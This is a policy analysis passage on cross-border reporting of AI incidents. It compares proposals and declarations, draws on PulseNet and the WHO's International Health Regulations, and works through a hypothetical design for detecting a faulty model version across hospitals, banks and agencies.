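*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report for flaws that outside researchers find in general-purpose models. The report would list the affected versions, and a coordination centre would pass it to every company whose products may have the same flaw. This would spread a warning well across borders and companies, but only after somebody had identified the flaw, which nobody has done in the running example.

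*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) proposes a global database of AI failures in financial trading. Only regulators would submit reports, each with 15 mandatory fields. The database would omit all dates to protect firms' trading secrets, so an analyst could not check whether several failures followed the same model update. A yes-or-no field for whether a failure occurred within two weeks of a model update would restore much of this information while revealing less than an exact date. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok tested the design on 2,999 synthetic incidents, which can show that the fields work together but not that real reports would reveal a shared failure.

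Governments have also begun to discuss sharing reports internationally. In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement led by Finland and Norway. They asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. The statement does not list collecting or analysing incident reports among the institution's tasks.

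Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a more specific proposal at a follow-up meeting on 28 October. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), participating countries would agree on incident categories and fields, then try exchanging reports securely. Businesses, governments and other users could report failures and near misses that no law requires them to report. The hospital, the bank and the benefits agency in the running example could all report as users. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that Finland and Norway promised expert talks but gave no timetable and did not say the pilot would go ahead.

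Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a further statement on 9 November, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). They committed to early warning systems and recognised the value of sharing signals that precede serious harm. On a joint mechanism, they agreed only on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the initiative is too weak.

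| Proposal | Who reports | To whom | What they share | Who analyses | Patterns across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Organisations named in law, volunteers and the public | An independent outside body | Standard incident fields | An investigation agency | Not covered |
| Wei and Heim | Many groups, through several channels | US regulators and other agencies | Depends on the channel | Depends on the channel | Not covered |
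| GovAI | Developers | US state and EU authorities | Incidents, near misses and lessons | Independent investigators, for serious cases | Lessons reach other companies, but no pooled reports |
| Longpre and colleagues | Researchers and users | Providers and a coordination centre | Flaws and affected versions | Providers and others who receive the report | Covered once somebody has found the flaw |
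| Gupta and colleagues | Financial regulators | A global database | 15 fields, without dates | Regulators, with partial public access | Covered, for trading only |
| Singapore's pilot | Governments, businesses and other users | Participating countries | Failures and near misses | Undecided | Covered |
| Finland and Norway's call | Governments | One another | Serious incidents | Unspecified | Covered in principle |

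A shared database would also need a way to identify the model involved in each incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, explains that investigators often cannot determine which system caused an incident, how it had been modified, or where else it is in use. Confidentiality clauses typically prevent developers and deployers from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly blame the other.

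### How PulseNet matches food-poisoning cases

PulseNet, a US laboratory network, links food-poisoning cases even when neither the patients nor their doctors suspect a connection. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set it up in 1996, three years after an *E. coli* outbreak from undercooked hamburgers killed four children. State and local laboratories read the genetic fingerprint of the bacterium from each patient's sample and upload it to a national database. If several fingerprints match closely, investigators ask those patients what they ate.

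This is shared-database reporting with a reliable identifier. Local staff keep the samples and do many of the interviews, while analysts can compare cases from across the country. The fingerprint comes from the bacterium itself, so it does not depend on anyone guessing the cause correctly.

Scharff and colleagues (2016), in *An Economic Evaluation of PulseNet*, estimated that the network prevents about 276,000 illnesses a year, nearly all of them *Salmonella* infections, mainly because food companies take more care when investigators can trace outbreaks to them. Better recalls prevented roughly another 20,000 illnesses. The network cost public agencies about $7 million a year and saved over $500 million in medical costs and lost work. These figures come from a statistical model rather than an experiment, so other improvements in food safety could account for part of the benefit.

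More precise identification also seems to help. In September 2013, US agencies began sequencing the whole genome of the bacterium in every *Listeria* sample, where they had previously used a less precise method. They solved two outbreaks in the year before the change, five in the first year after it and nine in the second. The numbers are small, and investigators still needed interviews and food records, but the increase supports recording an AI model's exact version as well as its name.

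The comparison with AI is limited because a close bacterial match often points to one contaminated source, whereas thousands of products may use the same model version without any fault. Matching reports by version alone is therefore weak evidence of a shared failure, so the type of error has to match as well. An AI-written summary also doesn't reliably show which model wrote it, so the version has to come from the vendor's or provider's records.

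### One design, step by step

Suppose the provider updates its model, here called Model A, from version 7.1 to 7.2 on 1 March. All three organisations notice that a document's exception is missing from the AI's answer, and each takes the full 15 days to report it. The reporting scheme accepts minor harms and near misses, since otherwise the bank would have nothing to report. These are the three records:

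| Field | Portuguese hospital | Irish bank | Finnish agency | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | MedBrief 3.1 | BankHelp 5 | ClaimAssist 8 | The deployer |
| Date of event | 4 March | 11 March | 19 March | The deployer |
| Request number | From the tool's log | From the assistant's log | From the tool's log | The vendor |
| Model and version | Model A, 7.2 | Model A, 7.2 | Model A, 7.2 | The register |
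| Type of error | Omitted a stated condition | Omitted a stated condition | Omitted a stated condition | The deployer, from a fixed list |
| Harm | Serious | Minor | Moderate | The deployer |
| Report arrives | 19 March | 26 March | 3 April | The database |

#### The identifier

A product register, like the European medicines dictionary, supplies the model and version if each vendor updates its entry whenever it changes the model. For the hospital's report, the register should give the version in use on 4 March, because the vendor may have switched models before the report arrives.

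Many developer interfaces already return a request number with each answer. If the vendor saves it, the provider can find the exact request that produced the bad summary. But if the provider deletes customers' requests after 30 days, the Portuguese request disappears on 3 April, the day the third report arrives. The database should therefore automatically order the provider to preserve data after the first report, without waiting for a pattern.

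#### One submission

The hospital submits one form, which Portuguese officials and central analysts can read at the same time. The central analysts see only the fields they need for comparison, and Irish and Finnish officials can search those fields too. Patient records stay in Portugal, and the Portuguese authority can call the hospital and order it to stop using the tool.

With central reporting, the central office would see the third report the same day, 3 April. With federated reporting and a 30-day relay lag, it would not see the report until 3 May. With distributed analysis, the date would depend on when somebody thought to look for missing exceptions.

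#### The clustering rule

The database counts reports with the same model version and type of error, whatever the level of harm. It counts each vendor only once in any 30-day period, so that one troubled product can't set off an alarm by itself. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, warn that officials may struggle to apply legal tests such as a breach of fundamental rights under time pressure, and suggest measurable substitutes. A type of error such as "omitted a stated condition" is easier to check than a legal test.

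How many vendors should it take to raise an alarm? Suppose the database tracks 50 model versions and 20 types of error, which makes 1,000 combinations, and each combination attracts an average of 0.6 unrelated reports a month. The fault adds three reports a month to one of them. If reports arrive independently, the choice looks like this:

| Vendors needed for an alarm | False alarms a month, all combinations | Chance of catching the fault in a given month |
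|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.4 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 29% |

With a threshold of five, staff would see a false alarm only about once every two and a half months, but they would probably miss the fault in its first month. A threshold of three works better if an alarm first leads to a quick technical check rather than a full investigation. The three cases in the running example would just reach that threshold.

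Screening each region's reports separately, as is done for medicines, can catch a fault that affects only one language. The regional screens need a lower threshold than the overall alarm, which three reports from one region would already trigger. If the database also raised an alarm whenever two vendors in one of five equal regions reported the same error, there would be as many as 33 more false alarms a month.

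#### The query to the provider

On 3 April the third report triggers a query to the provider, which has seven days to answer. The provider checks its logs to see which products used version 7.2 and when each one switched. It then reruns the three saved requests on both versions.

Suppose it runs the Portuguese request 20 times on each version, and version 7.2 omits the blood-thinner warning six times while version 7.1 never does. If the versions were equally reliable, the chance of all six failures occurring in version 7.2 would be about 1%. Similar results for the Irish and Finnish requests would make coincidence very unlikely.

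Rare errors require a larger test. If the old version drops an exception in 2 of every 1,000 summaries and the new one in 6, testing each on 1,000 documents would produce about two errors and six, a difference that could easily be chance. Testing each on 5,000 would produce about 10 and 30, a gap of about three standard deviations, which would be hard to dismiss as chance.

#### The notice

On 10 April the provider alerts every vendor using version 7.2, and each vendor alerts its customers. The notice includes the version number, the error, a test document without personal data, and a suggested temporary fix, such as returning to version 7.1. It does not identify the hospital. Deployers then check their own records and report whatever they find to the database.

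The warning arrived 37 days after the Portuguese error. The third event happened 15 days after that error, the agency took another 15 days to report it, and the provider took seven more to answer. If all three organisations had reported immediately, the notice could have gone out on 26 March, so shortening the reporting deadline is the easiest way to reduce the delay.

### The case for national detection

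A capable national authority might not need the other reports. The Portuguese report arrives on 19 March. If Portugal's authority could send the same query to the provider, it could have the test results by 26 March, before the Finnish report arrives. It could then warn every deployer 15 days sooner than under the clustering rule. British and American investigators similarly traced the Boeing 777 engine fault from two well-recorded flights.

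This is a strong argument for national reporting, but it depends on the authority suspecting the model and the error being easy to reproduce. The argument would be strongest for a serious injury with a complete log. A fee mistake at a bank would rarely justify a technical inquiry, and a fault that appears once in 200 runs might not show up in 20. The design should therefore let any national authority query the provider after a single serious event and use the clustering rule for weaker evidence.

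National offices also know things that are hard to record on a form. A Portuguese official may know that the hospital changed its records system the same week, which could explain the missing warning without any fault in the model. With a shared database, that official still receives the report first-hand and can add a comment for the central analysts. Countries could divide the analysis by model, as European drug regulators divide it by active substance, so that local offices keep their technical skills.

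The 737 MAX groundings also showed the value of independent national judgement. National authorities can disagree only if they can see the evidence and keep the power to restrict a product. Sharing reports preserves both, but a central system that sent authorities only its conclusions would not.

### Secrecy and legal risk

Governments may refuse to send incident files abroad because the files contain personal data or reveal weaknesses in public services. Central analysts need only a few fields from each file to make a first match. Even those fields can identify an organisation, for example if only one hospital in a small country uses a particular product. The database could hide the product's name from foreign officials and show them only the model, the error and a general sector.

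Security agencies are likely to withhold more. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treats AI development as critical to national security. Governments are unlikely to share reports they classify as security information, and no database design can fix that. A fault in a widely used model may still appear in ordinary products, so losing the classified reports would delay detection but might not prevent it.

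Organisations that report, by contrast, fear giving a regulator or an injured customer evidence against them. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements that encourage candid, early reports. Wei and Heim note that people may trust an agency more if it cannot punish them, and that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make the regulators themselves look bad.

This conflicts with the single submission, because the national regulator that reads it may also impose fines. One solution is to let regulators see the full text of reports that the law requires and have a separate body handle voluntary ones, as NASA does for American aviation. Protection from fines would not stop a lawsuit, but US law offers a model for that. Since 2005, courts have generally been unable to use certain safety reports that hospitals prepare for recognised patient safety organisations.

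Legal protection should not hide the original event. The hospital would still have to treat the patient and keep its ordinary records, and a court could still use those records.

### Overload and breakdowns

With the thresholds above, the overall and regional screens together could produce up to 56 false alarms a month, or two to three per working day. That is manageable if most need only an automated test. But the estimate assumes 600 unrelated reports a month. At ten times that volume, each combination would average six unrelated reports a month, and almost all would reach three. The office would then have to raise the threshold, use more specific error types, or compare the share of each model's reports that involve a given error with the share for other models, as drug regulators do with medicines.

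The office could use software to sort reports into error types, but a language model might omit the detail that matters. If the office used Model A 7.2, for example, the model might leave the missing exception out of its description. A model from another provider would reduce this risk, but the studies of correlated errors suggest it would not remove it. Staff should therefore read a random sample of the original reports.

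A central database can also lose its funding, as CVE nearly did, but national copies and several funders would reduce that risk. Cost is a weaker objection, because the set-up costs of the three designs in the EU's study of financial reporting differed by only a few million euros.

### Providers and models without one

The design depends heavily on the provider, which holds the logs, runs the test and contacts the vendors. The provider may have good reasons to answer honestly, but it also has an interest in blaming a vendor's instructions or calling the error normal. Airbus and Boeing both had detailed information about faults in their aircraft and judged them less serious than they turned out to be.

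An independent laboratory could repeat the test through the provider's public interface. To allow comparisons after a version is no longer available, it would have to run a standard set of documents on each new version at release. These tests would not show which products used a version or recover the original request, so a legal duty to preserve those records, with penalties for destroying them, would still be necessary.

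Developers already share some information with one another. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, but how the companies use it is unclear. It probably would not cover an ordinary fault in summarising documents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also concentrates on large-scale risks such as biological misuse and loss of control.

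Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often have no provider that can search logs or contact users. But they are easier to identify in one respect, because a deployer doesn't have to rely on a vendor's honesty. The deployer can compute a hash, a short code derived from the model's file, and identical files always produce the same hash.

But even a tiny change to a model produces a completely different hash. If the Portuguese and Finnish vendors each fine-tuned the same model, their hashes would not reveal the relationship, whereas bacterial genomes can show that two samples are closely related. The register would also have to record the original model, perhaps using the family trees that researchers have reconstructed for models on Hugging Face.

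Investigators could download both the old and new versions and test them without anyone's permission. Warning users would be harder, because an agency that copied the model a year ago might never see a notice posted on the download site. Registered vendors could receive a direct warning, but private users would have to rely on public announcements.

### When a government stays silent

Neither the United States nor China signed the September call or the Paris Declaration. A reporting system without them could miss reports from two of the largest AI markets and lack authority over many of the main providers. Singapore's senior minister of state Tan Kiat How argues that countries with different rules can still agree on incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Agreement on categories would help, but a government could still decide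 not to report.

The International Health Regulations show what a central body can do in that situation. These rules bind 196 parties, and the World Health Organization (WHO) administers them. A country must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that could become an international health emergency. WHO does not have to wait for this notice:

1. It can collect information from news reports, scientists and other countries.
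2. It asks the country where the event is happening to verify the information, and the country should give at least an initial reply within 24 hours.
3. It offers to help assess the risk.
4. If the country refuses and the danger is great enough, WHO can share what it knows with other governments.

WHO's director-general can also declare an international emergency without the affected country's consent. These powers don't allow WHO to enter a country by force or fine a government for failing to report.

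In September 2019 WHO used publicity instead. After receiving unofficial reports of possible Ebola in Tanzania, it asked the government for clinical details and test results. Tanzania said it had no Ebola cases but did not supply the information. WHO then stated publicly that it could not fully assess the risk. The statement warned other countries but did not produce the missing data.

The system was too slow at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 WHO staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The next day WHO asked China to verify the report, and China provided information on 3 January. Scientists in China published the virus's genome on 11 January, more than a week after laboratories there first decoded it. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January. An independent panel later concluded that WHO could have done so by 22 January,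 and called for WHO to have the power to publish information without a government's approval.

A central body can also have the necessary information and still act too late. In the 2014 Ebola epidemic, WHO had reports from Guinea by March but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when more than 900 people had died.

Reporting can also harm the country that does it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The first government to report a fault in a popular AI model might similarly see customers abandon its companies' products. Notices that identified the model version but not the country that reported first would reduce that risk.

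An international AI office could be given powers like WHO's to use unofficial information, request verification and warn others without the consent of the country concerned. It would also have an advantage over WHO, which could not obtain samples of the new virus without help from a country that had them. If the same model version is on sale in Finland, investigators there can test it even if the provider's home government refuses to cooperate. They would still need the provider to identify everyone affected, and they could not test a model that runs only inside the uncooperative country.
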